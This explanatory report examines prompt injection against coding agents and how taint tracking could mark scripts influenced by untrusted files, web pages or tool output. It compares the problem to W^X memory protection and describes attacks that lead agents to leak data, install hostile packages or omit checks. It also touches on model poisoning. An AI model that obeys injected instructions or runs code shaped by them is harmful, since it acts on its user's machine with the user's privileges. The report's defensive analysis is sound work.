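# Running code that an AI agent wrote after reading untrusted content

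## How a coding agent reads, writes and runs

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop until a task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Earlier programming assistants suggested code that a person then had to read, paste and run. A coding agent does these steps itself, often on the user's own computer, and it also reads a lot of text that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote.

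The security problem is that a coding agent reads text an outsider could have altered, then writes a program, then runs that program with its user's privileges. An outsider who can influence what the agent writes may therefore get a program of their choosing to run on a machine they have never had access to. Many systems now address a similar problem in computer memory by enforcing write-xor-execute (W^X), which allows a region of memory to be writable or executable but not both at once. The basic design of a coding agent has no such rule.

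### One turn of the loop

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The model itself only produces text. The harness is ordinary software that sends text to the model, picks out the requests in its reply, carries them out and returns the results. Each request to read, write, fetch or run something is a tool call. The model's context is all the text available to it when it makes a tool call.

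A coding agent doesn't need much code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) describes Ark, a small agent he built for teaching and research. Ark has 1,471 lines of code, and its loop takes up only 18 of them, yet with a small commercial model it solved eight of ten software-maintenance tasks. Commercial agents add a great deal around the loop, but according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the main ones, including Claude Code and Codex, use the same basic loop.

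Take a harmless example, which will serve from here on. An analyst receives a report from a supplier, saves it in a project folder on her laptop, and asks a coding agent to chart the quarterly figures in it. One turn, meaning everything between her request and the agent's final answer, might go like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the analyst's request. It sends all of this to the model.
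2. The model replies with a tool call asking for the report. The harness opens the file, adds its text to the end of the context and sends the whole thing back.
3. The model replies with another tool call, which contains a short Python script and a request to save it as analyse.py. The harness saves the file and adds a note that it has done so.
4. The model asks for analyse.py to run. The harness runs it on the laptop and adds whatever the script printed, error messages included.
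5. If the script failed, the model proposes a corrected version and the harness runs that. If it worked, the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call, and the turn ends.

Real turns can be far longer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its own product, Bolin (2026) says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. He adds that the main output is often the code on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

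The model keeps no memory between requests, as Valente explains, so the harness has to resend the context each time, as in step 2. In Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The supplier's report is therefore still in the context when the model writes analyse.py and when it corrects the script. It is also there if the analyst comes back an hour later with an unrelated request in the same conversation. Once the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may draw on the report.

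### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness labels the parts of the context. Codex gives each item in its first prompt a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Text from files and web pages comes in as tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this label is supposed to mark outside content, which the model should use but never obey. But the labels are only more text. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes, with the analyst's request and the supplier's sentences laid end to end.

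Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written or altered) that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model complies.

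SQL injection, the older attack in his title, makes a database run text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers know how to prevent it because a database engine treats commands and data differently and can accept data in a form it will never execute. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way careful programming eliminates SQL injection.

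Ye and colleagues tested how much role labels affect the way several models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then tried text that was phrased like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifier put the probability that this text came from the user at 88% and from a tool at 9%, so style outweighed the label. The same measure predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

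Training still helps models resist injected instructions. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, some of them working as coding agents. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the action was also hidden from the user, so the models presumably followed injected instructions somewhat more often than that. More recent models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was good at resisting attacks typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection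 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a coding agent.

Prompt injection attacks have changed along with the models, and blunt commands have given way to subtler requests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering. They make plausible requests in a colleague's tone, much as fraudsters do to trick office staff. A filter looking for such text must do something close to detecting a lie, often without the context it needs. Even a 2% success rate is useful to an attacker who can put the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

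### Whose authority the agent uses

The effects of an injected instruction depend on what the agent can do, and a coding agent can usually do whatever its user can. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Coding agents need this broad access because building software, testing it, fetching packages and recording changes all happen at the command line. Permission settings and sandboxes (enclosures that limit the files, network addresses and programs that running code can reach) can narrow the access. Without them, the operating system treats the agent's commands as the user's own.

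Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

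Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the output, he said, was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then pass on only the rights they had.

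*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) finds the same arrangement in coding agents. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model names the things the harness uses them on. The supplier in the example cannot run anything on the analyst's laptop, but the agent can, and the supplier's text influences what the agent does next. The agent's position is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because Tymshare's customer could slip in only a file name, while text in the agent's context can affect every line of a program it writes.

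David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and designing around the worst outcome that could follow. The engineers at OpenAI similarly reason that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the report is the source, and the tool call that runs analyse.py is the sink.

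### Where untrusted content comes from

Bouras and colleagues draw the line by origin. They trust the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings. Whatever comes out of the project folder or out of a command, they count as untrusted. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, add material from further afield. Their two lists together cover most of what an agent meets in ordinary work:

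- Project documentation, such as the README file that introduces a project. Any contributor can change it.
- Instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, and skill files, which hold reusable instructions for particular jobs.
- Comments in source code, and the manifests that list the packages a project depends on.
- Issues and pull requests, which are bug reports and proposed changes. On many public projects anyone with an account can submit them.
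- Web pages, including search results and online manuals.
- Program output, such as test results and error messages. If a program prints a sentence, that sentence enters the context.
- The descriptions that accompany outside tools, which the model relies on in choosing how to use them.

"Untrusted" refers to who could have written the text, and untrusted text may have nothing wrong with it. The supplier's report is untrusted even if the supplier is honest, because the analyst did not write it and cannot be sure that nobody tampered with it on the way.

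Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are harder to treat as untrusted than the other items on the list. A model could in principle treat a README only as information, but AGENTS.md is meant to direct the agent, and a developer who wrote her own would be annoyed if the agent ignored it. Bouras and colleagues still class it as untrusted because it is in the repository, where other people can edit it.

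Content can also be harmful without containing an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists malicious data separately from injected instructions. Its examples are a malicious software package and an attacker-supplied value for a sensitive financial field. Similarly, a false figure in the supplier's report would make the analyst's chart false without any prompt injection.

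### Three routes to execution

This report is about generated code, meaning scripts, programs and commands that the model wrote and the agent then runs. A simple example is analyse.py. The file did not exist until a moment before it ran, so nobody could have inspected it in advance or compared it with a known good copy. No outsider wrote any of it, but an outsider may have influenced the model while it was writing.

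An agent also runs code that somebody else wrote. To draw the chart, it might first install a plotting library, and analyse.py would then load and run that library's code. An ordinary test command also loads the project's own modules, as Bouras and colleagues point out, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run whatever contributors have put in those modules. Even Ark, which has no tool for running arbitrary commands, has one for running a project's tests. This danger is older than coding agents. A person who installed the same library or ran the same tests would run the same code.

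Sometimes the harness runs project files without any decision by the model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two cases, both of which occurred after the user told the agent that she trusted a project folder. Codex started a helper program named in the project's settings. Claude Code, while gathering start-up information, ran a program from the project in place of the user's own version-control tool. In each case the harness acted on the project's settings without a further check, before the user had typed a request or the model had produced any output. Codex already required a separate review for hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session, but not for helper programs. Datadog Security Labs reported no fix for either behaviour and advised developers to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script.

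People confuse these routes because all of them can start with the same malicious repository and end with an outsider's code running, or an outsider's wishes being carried out, under the user's privileges. They can also overlap, since an editor may later automatically run a file that an agent wrote. But the remedies differ. A harness can prompt the user before it acts on a project's settings, and a company can restrict which packages its staff install, because that code already exists and has an identifiable source. The model, however, wrote analyse.py during the task, from a context that held both the analyst's request and the supplier's text, and the file doesn't record how much each contributed.

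## Writable and executable memory, and how far the comparison holds

A computer keeps programs and their data in the same memory, and a byte looks the same whether it belongs to a program or to data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, points out that compilers exist only because a program can treat instructions as data and so write another program. This design also gives attackers a way to turn input into code.

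Suppose a program reserves memory for a name typed into a form but doesn't check the name's length. A name that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the processor's next instruction. If the attacker has chosen the input well, the processor then executes the input itself with the program's privileges. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency response team, attributes this to mistakes in storing the data, which turn a string of characters into machine code.

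Programmers can prevent these buffer overflows by checking every length, or by using a language that does the checking. W^X is meant for software whose programmers did neither. The bug remains and still lets the input into memory, but the input can't run as code.

### Permissions on memory pages

Operating systems manage memory in pages, which are small fixed-size blocks, and can give each page separate permissions to read, write and execute. Hardware that keeps code and data apart is much older than W^X. Programs on the Burroughs 5000, introduced in 1961, reached everything in memory through tagged descriptors, and could not modify code through a code descriptor or execute data through a data descriptor. Later desktop machines lacked this protection. On Intel's 386 and its successors, the page table (the processor's record of each page) had no separate execute permission, so a program could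 generally run any page it could read.

The name W^X comes from OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like operating system. Its founder, de Raadt (2003), observed in *recent security changes in openbsd* that most buffer overflow attacks rely on memory "which they can write to, and then jump to", and asked whether a normal program needed any such memory. Programs did have some, in two tables that help them find functions in shared libraries. OpenBSD's developers moved these tables into separate segments, aiming to ensure that no page would ever be writable and executable at once. When a user asked how the changes would affect installing and running software, de Raadt replied, "Zero. It's invisible." Only the text editor Emacs had needed a workaround.

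The hardware was more of an obstacle. *OpenBSD 3.3 released* (Miller, 2003) listed W^X for only four processor families, which did not include the Intel chips in most PCs. On those chips, the system could only set a single boundary in memory, allowing execution below it and forbidding it above. AMD's 64-bit processors, which arrived the same year, solved this with a no-execute bit for each page. If the operating system has set the bit, the processor raises a fault instead of running anything from that page. Linux and Windows both supported it by August 2004, and Microsoft called its version Data Execution Prevention. The check does not depend on the page's contents, so an attacker cannot get past it by rewriting them.

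### Compilers that write code while a program runs

W^X had an exception from the start. In an August 2003 reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, de Raadt described it as OpenBSD's default, which held until a program requested memory that was both writable and executable. Just-in-time compilers have the best reason to request such memory. A web browser receives a page's JavaScript as text and translates the parts that run most often into machine code, which makes them several times faster. Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* explains that the compiler has to write to memory and then execute what it wrote, and that an attacker can run arbitrary code by using memory that allows both.

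In December 2015, De Mooij wrote in *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox* that almost all just-in-time (JIT) compilers still kept compiled code in memory that was both writable and executable, because they often need to patch that code. He had just changed this in Firefox. Pages of compiled code were now executable but not writable, and the browser made a page writable only while patching it. Two standard benchmarks ran less than 1% slower, and an older one, whose tests mostly finish in a few milliseconds, ran up to 4% slower.

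Mozilla later gave up much of this protection in Firefox 116, released in 2023. Writing as jandem in *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process*, de Mooij had reported that it was slowing page loads and a newer benchmark. He added that V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, had recently disabled its own version for performance reasons and because there were known ways around it. The developers of V8 explain that when a page is temporarily writable for the compiler, it is writable for the whole program, so an attacker may be able to trigger a write from another thread (a part of the program running in parallel) then. They address this by using permissions that apply to one thread only.

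Apple now builds this into its rules for apps on its own processors. An app that adopts Apple's stricter security settings needs special permission to compile code as it runs, and it gets a single region of memory for this. Under the strictest arrangement, only functions on a fixed list can write to the region. If the app adds to the list while starting up, it should freeze the list before it processes any untrusted input. Each function has to check the new instructions as if an attacker controlled them. The region is writable only for the thread running the function, and it becomes executable again when the function finishes. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a compiler of the same name that goes further. The compiler has a safety proof that extends down to the machine code, and it copies finished code into fresh pages, makes them executable and never makes them writable again.

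These measures control how code gets into executable memory, but a browser still has no reason to trust the code itself, because a stranger wrote the JavaScript. *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a conference talk, points out that one logic bug in the compiler can let that JavaScript produce unsafe machine code, even if the compiler is written in a memory-safe language. V8's developers have therefore worked on containing the damage instead of trying to prove the whole compiler correct.

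### The comparison in four steps

Several authors have linked this history to prompt injection. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier groups prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection because in each case a computer mistakes data for instructions. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) match the two fields term by term, with the model's internal representations corresponding to shared memory. They call the analogy explanatory and do not use it in their proof. In the position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities refer to W^X and describe separating instructions from data in a model's context as the analogous need. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use Data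 Execution Prevention as their comparison and describe the agent's problem as "analogous but harder".

These comparisons are mostly about the moment when a model takes outside text for an instruction. Extended to the programs that a coding agent goes on to write and run, the analogy becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Outsiders can write into the agent's context.
2. The context shapes the code that the model writes.
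3. The code runs with the user's full privileges.
4. So outsiders can influence what runs with the user's full privileges.

**Writing into the context** doesn't require a flaw. The supplier's report is in the context because the analyst asked for a chart of it. Refusing all untrusted content would make most agents useless because, as *APEX* (2026) observes, a summary of a web page has to depend on the page. But not every task requires the model to read the content. Tiwari and Williams (2026), in *Execute-Only Agents*, propose that the model write its script without reading the data. They judged that about 78% of 97 benchmark tasks would allow this, but had not yet tested the design.

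Untrusted text has to have some influence on the code, since analyse.py must use the column names in the report. Pant and colleagues describe how this influence happens inside the model. At each layer, the model updates its representation of the current position using a weighted sum of contributions from the text so far. This sum splits into a part from trusted text and a part from untrusted text. Unless all the weights on untrusted text are zero, the supplier's words enter the calculation that produces the next token of the script.

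They also tried five known injection techniques on two small models. Both models refused every time, but several of the attacks changed the length, framing or wording of the answers. The experiment involved no code, and an attacker would have little use for a differently worded refusal. But it shows that an injected instruction can affect a model's output even when the model refuses to follow it.

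It is therefore safe to conclude that an attacker can influence the code the agent writes, but much less safe to conclude that the attacker can control it. A successful buffer overflow lets the attacker choose the exact instructions that run. Injected text gives the attacker only some chance that the model will write roughly what they wanted, and in Gray Swan's contest about 3% of attempts succeeded.

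The premise that the code runs with full privileges is usually true, but a sandbox can make it false even if the other two premises still hold. W^X is no precedent for sandboxing, because it stops some code from running but doesn't reduce the privileges of the code that does run.

### Where the comparison fails

In a buffer overflow, the program that runs is made of the attacker's own bytes. A language model writes new text, so analyse.py might contain nothing from the supplier's report except a few column names, whether or not the report affected what the script does. This makes attacks less reliable, but it also removes evidence that defenders have in a buffer overflow, where code that arrived as input is still in the memory page that received it. The agent's input and code are in separate files, with no bytes in common that would prove a connection.

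No hardware bit marks a sentence as data, either, and Pant and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably reconstruct such a mark itself. They consider the best possible test for guessing whether an internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the test's error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions don't overlap, so with any overlap the test will sometimes be wrong.

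At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word gets the same representation whoever wrote it. Across three tokenizers, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages. In deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its surroundings, the proof assumes an overlap. The supporting evidence is a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the two kinds of text were closest at the input, furthest apart at layer 8 and closer again by the last layer. But system prompts and chat messages also differ in subject and style, so the measurement can't isolate the effect of origin. Ye and colleagues' experiment, which held the wording constant and varied only the role label, is better evidence that models confuse the two kinds of text. The theorem also doesn't apply to any system where something outside the model decides which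 tool calls go ahead.

*ASIDE* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a no-execute bit for text, a change to the model's architecture that rotates the numerical representation of every data token. This gives the model an explicit sign, from the first layer onward, of which tokens are executable. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. That seems generous, because the rotated tokens still go into the same model, which has to learn what the rotation means, whereas a processor doesn't have to learn to obey the no-execute bit. The stated benefit is that the model can more easily avoid executing an injection. Pirch and colleagues conclude that defences against prompt injection are not a robust enforcement boundary, and want labels and checks outside the model to provide that enforcement.

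The biggest difference is that a coding agent is supposed to write code and then run it. W^X placed little burden on ordinary programs because they had no need to do this. Applying it literally to an agent's files would achieve little. A harness could make analyse.py read-only before running it, so that nobody could alter the script between a review and the run, but the supplier's text would already have influenced what the agent wrote.

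This makes the agent more like a just-in-time compiler than an ordinary program with a buffer overflow. *A-JIT* (2026) draws the same parallel for reasons unrelated to security, in a proposal for applications that agents finish building while people use them. Some of the compiler writers' precautions carry over. A harness can check each script before it runs, as Apple requires for compiled code, and can assume that an attacker influenced it.

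The check is harder to define for code an agent writes, however. A compiler's output has to behave as its source code specifies, and engineers can test or even prove that it does, whereas a request to an agent such as "Chart the quarterly figures" doesn't specify one correct program.

Browsers can also identify where a script came from. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, web pages mostly load scripts from explicit addresses over authenticated connections, and browsers can restrict which scripts load and confine embedded content. It is much harder to establish where an agent's instructions came from. A browser therefore runs a stranger's JavaScript with limited rights, but analyse.py runs with the analyst's rights even though a stranger's text may have influenced the code.

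### Scripts and reused code

One could object that W^X would never have applied to analyse.py, because a Python script isn't machine code. The interpreter is machine code and sits in executable pages. It reads the script as data and carries out the operations it describes, so the script can stay in non-executable memory. Similarly, de Mooij notes that most functions on the web run too few times to be worth compiling, so Firefox only interprets them and the memory protection doesn't apply.

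The objection is right, and it limits what the comparison can show. The analyst's laptop could enforce W^X perfectly and the script would still run, so the agent has not defeated an existing protection. De Raadt's reasoning still applies. He found the combination of permissions that an attack relied on and asked who really needed it. For scripts, a rule based on the answer has to apply at the point where the harness passes a file to the interpreter, because the processor cannot distinguish a script from other data.

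W^X also left a gap in memory protection, since attackers learned to make a program misuse code already in its executable memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats W^X as foundational. Pant and colleagues place it within about three decades of layered defences, none of which was enough alone. De Raadt had also presented W^X as only one of four changes that together would be a "royal pain" for the typical attacker.

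Agents have a similar gap because they come with tools that the harness already trusts, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data can get into the arguments of a tool call. If the harness blocked every script written after the agent had read the supplier's report, analyse.py wouldn't run even if it was harmless, and the analyst wouldn't get her chart, but the agent could still misuse its other tools.

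## What makes generated code tainted

To avoid blocking harmless scripts along with dangerous ones, a harness has to identify which scripts the supplier's report affected. Security researchers call a mark that records this effect "taint". They have spent fifty years working out how taint should spread, but nearly always in ordinary programs.

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) defines a value in a running program as tainted if its computation depends on data from a taint source, such as network input. A taint policy specifies which inputs start out tainted, how taint spreads as the program computes, and what the system checks before it acts. A typical policy for catching attacks taints all input and anything calculated from it, and halts the program before it can jump to a tainted address. This stops a buffer overflow attack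 in which input replaces the address of the next instruction.

By the same reasoning, analyse.py is tainted if untrusted content affected what the model wrote in it. The mark indicates to the harness only that someone other than the analyst may have influenced the script, not that the script is malicious, so a review or a sandbox may be worthwhile.

A taint system can mark values that don't derive from an untrusted source (overtainting) or miss values that do (undertainting). Most of the disagreement about generated code is over which of these errors to accept.

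### Copying and influence

The supplier's report can affect analyse.py by copying, when a string from the report appears in the script, or by influence, when the report changes which function, file or package the agent chooses. The two often occur together, since an agent that follows a recommendation to use a package also has to copy its name. But the report can also influence the script without any of its text appearing there. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in agents, says recent defences show that unsafe behaviour can arise "from influence, not content alone".

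*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of an input is preserved in a language model's output. The study used 8,119 pairs from real applications, each consisting of a value inserted into a prompt and the output that followed, and graded them on a five-level scale. From most to least preserved, the levels are the exact wording, the same meaning in other words, a summary, a single signal (such as a rating of 4 for a product review), and nothing. About 93% of the values left some trace in the output.

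The scale measures how much information gets through, which is a poor guide to how much harm that information can do. For example, a single yes-or-no answer is enough to make an agent leave out a safety check.

### Explicit and implicit flows

The classical theory of information flow already covers influence without copying. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, defined an explicit flow as the result of a statement that directly transfers information to a variable, as when a program sets y to the value of x. An implicit flow occurs when a condition determines whether such a statement runs. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a two-line example in which x is either 0 or 1:

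- y := 1
- if x = 0 then y := 0

No statement copies x into y, but y always equals x at the end, even when x is 1 and the second assignment never runs. Information can therefore flow through a step that the program skips.

Both papers were mainly about keeping secrets out of public outputs. The same rules work for integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from affecting trusted decisions. In the agent's case, x is the supplier's report and y is the script.

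Denning and Denning also showed that no procedure can decide exactly which programs are secure, because it would have to solve the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program ever finishes). Their method instead checks every flow that the program's text specifies, including flows that can never happen when the program runs, so it rejects some safe programs.

Many practical taint-tracking tools instead ignore conditions altogether, even though they then miss implicit flows, because following conditions can mark too much data as tainted. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2022) describes a debugging tool that marked almost all of one application's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure when it followed conditions as well as assignments.

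### Why a model hides implicit flows

In an ordinary program, you can find the condition in the source code, usually as an "if" statement. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that a language model's branching happens invisibly within its weights. If analyse.py lacks a check, the log of tool calls doesn't show whether the model left it out because of a sentence in the report or would have left it out anyway.

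Ordinary code scanners are little help here. According to Xu and colleagues, the mature scanners CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's output as opaque and never mark it as a source of taint, so they lose track of any data flow that passes through the model.

Code that a program skips can reveal a secret even when the code is visible. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found such a leak in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program and a special interpreter tracks labels while running it. When a program branched on a secret, the interpreter raised a variable's label only if the branch taken assigned to that variable. On the other branch, the variable kept its old value and its public label, and the unchanged value revealed the secret. A monitor that only tracks execution can't taint an assignment that never runs. Garby and colleagues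 instead propose a system that gives the whole conversation the combined label of every message sent in it and extends labels to code that the model generates.

### Three tests for taint

Nobody can trace through a model's weights how untrusted content affected the code it generated, so a harness needs a practical substitute. The proposals use three tests, which differ in how much they mark as tainted.

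A copying test marks a script as tainted if text from an untrusted source appears in it, word for word or paraphrased. The test is easy to run and gives a reviewer specific text to check. However, it misses cases where the source caused the agent to leave something out, and it gives false alarms when the agent would have used the same words anyway.

An influence test marks a script as tainted if the agent would have written something different had the source been neutral. Cai and colleagues use this comparison in NeuroTaint, a tool that audits an agent's log after a run. NeuroTaint first checks for copied or reworded text. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same tool call with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder. They tested it on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow. It found 187 of the 200 flows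 and raised 16 false alarms. It found the flow in 37 of the 40 scenarios that needed the comparison.

Those are good results, but they depend on a model's estimate of what an agent would have done. The comparison also works poorly for analyse.py because a bland placeholder has no column names. The script would have to change without them, so the test would mark it as tainted even if the report had influenced nothing that matters.

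An exposure test marks as tainted everything the model writes while untrusted content is in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) does this in its basic planner, where each response inherits the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions that went into it. The paper calls this approach "sound" but says it "may be overly conservative". Its other planner, FIDES, extends the basic one with ways to hide untrusted content from the model. Under the corresponding rule for actions in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), an action may go ahead only if the model's decision to take it rests exclusively on trusted inputs. Applying an exposure test requires an accurate record of what the model read, but no understanding of the model itself.

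The drawback is that the mark soon covers everything. Because the supplier's report stays in the context, even a later script for an unrelated job is tainted. Summarising the conversation doesn't remove the taint, because a summary of untrusted text is itself untrusted, as *SPA* (2026) explains for an email.

Xu and colleagues examined 353 combinations of an input and a dangerous operation, such as executing code or querying a database. Human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the input could reach the operation in 110 of them. Treating every model output as tainted caught all 110 but also flagged the other 243, so only 31.2% of the alarms were right. The researchers then used their finer labels to rule out inputs that the model had ignored, and a second model to trace the surrounding code. This raised the share of correct alarms to between 70% and 74%, which leaves reviewers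 much less work, but it missed 6% to 12% of the real cases.

When Cai and colleagues ran FIDES on their scenarios, it missed 92 of the 200 flows and raised 106 false alarms, although an exposure test should in theory miss nothing. Forty of the misses came from four agent frameworks in which FIDES raised no alarms at all, which looks more like a failure to attach labels than a flaw in the test. Other misses came from flows that lost their labels when they crossed between sessions.

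Some researchers are looking for a middle way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a method that identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those alone so that it can carry a less restrictive label. *GIF* (2026) treats taint as a matter of degree, measuring how much small changes to each span of input shift the model's output. With a threshold on that measure, scripts that the report barely influenced would not count as tainted. But as with the one-word answer, a small shift may be all that separates a script with a safety check from one without.

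### Six versions of analyse.py

The tests give different answers in cases that come up in ordinary work:

| Version of analyse.py | Copying test | Influence test | Exposure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a column name from the report | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted |
| Uses a calculation the report recommends | Clean, unless the test recognises a paraphrase | Tainted if the agent would have calculated differently | Tainted |
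| Loads a package the report suggests | Tainted, but only by the name | Tainted if the agent would have chosen differently | Tainted |
| Lacks a check the report called unnecessary | Clean | Tainted if the agent would have included it | Tainted |
| Existed before the agent opened the report, and reads it when run | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Has clean text but imports a tainted module | Clean | Clean | Clean |

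A script can't chart the report without copying the column name from it, so a harness can't simply ban tainted code. A looser rule could exempt strings that serve only as labels for data. This is reasonable unless the script passes one of those strings to something that interprets text as commands, which would allow the same kind of attack as SQL injection.

The supplier's report might recommend excluding a discontinued product when calculating growth. The agent turns this into a formula that shares no wording with the report. The analyst may want that exclusion, in which case a strict rule interrupts her unnecessarily. Under a loose rule, though, a supplier can make its own figures look better without the chart being marked as using the supplier's method. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated origin could justify narrower taint in some cases, such as when documentation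 carries a valid signature. A signature would show that the supplier wrote the recommendation, but the analyst would still have to decide whether to trust the supplier's arithmetic.

The suggested dependency is more dangerous because a harmless package name can load harmful code. Kim, Trampert and colleagues use such a case to motivate FLOWSH, an agent shell that tracks labels. An agent researching related work reads an untrusted PDF containing an instruction to install a package, which then sends a confidential design document to the attacker. Whether the script is tainted depends on who chose the package. If the analyst had named it herself, the choice would be clean, even though strangers wrote the package. A rule that tainted every script that loads outside code would mark almost all data analysis in Python.

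The best argument for the exposure test is that untrusted content can cause an agent to leave out a check. Suppose the agent would normally confirm that the quarterly figures add up to the annual total, but omits this check because the report it reads says auditors have already done it. The resulting script contains nothing from the report, so inspecting its text won't reveal the influence. Denning's definition still covers this case, because an implicit flow can result from not executing a statement. An influence test can catch it in principle, but only by comparing the script with the one the agent would have written without the report's claim, and a model may include the check on one attempt and omit it on the next without any outside influence.

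In the last two cases, the script passes all three tests because they check how the agent wrote it, but the taint enters when the script runs.

If the agent writes a script before reading the supplier's report, the script's text is untainted, provided nothing else untrusted was in the context. Tiwari and Williams propose this arrangement for execute-only agents. When the script runs on the report, the chart it produces and anything it prints still depend on the report. The harness adds the printed output to the context, so treating it as trusted would let the supplier's words in unmarked. FLOWSH tracks which files a command reads as it runs and labels the output accordingly. Tainting the script itself would be too strict, since it might later run on the analyst's own figures.

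Suppose the agent wrote a helper module yesterday, after reading the report, and today, in a new conversation, it writes an analyse.py that imports the helper. Denning and Denning treat flows as transitive: if information flows from x to y and from y to z, it flows from x to z. Running analyse.py also runs the helper, so the run is tainted even though the text written today is clean. If this rule were ignored, one intermediate file would be enough to remove the taint. Enforcing it spreads the mark to everything that uses the helper, which could be most of the project after a few months, unless somebody reviews the helper and endorses it.

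### Mistakes and poisoned training data

A script can also be dangerous without being tainted. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) distinguishes three origins of insecure code. The model may write bad code with no attacker involved. A 2022 study cited in the paper found weaknesses in roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios. An attacker may have poisoned the training data so that the model learned to write insecure code in certain situations. Or an attacker may have put something in the model's context.

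Only the last of these makes code tainted in the sense used here. With poisoned training data, the script can serve an attacker even if every file the model reads is trustworthy, so labels on the context won't reveal the problem. Poisoning also requires a different kind of access. The survey by Kim and colleagues lists model poisoning under internal adversaries, who can reach the agent's own components, and prompt injection through outside content under external adversaries. Calling all of a poisoned model's output tainted would mark every script, so the label wouldn't help tell them apart.

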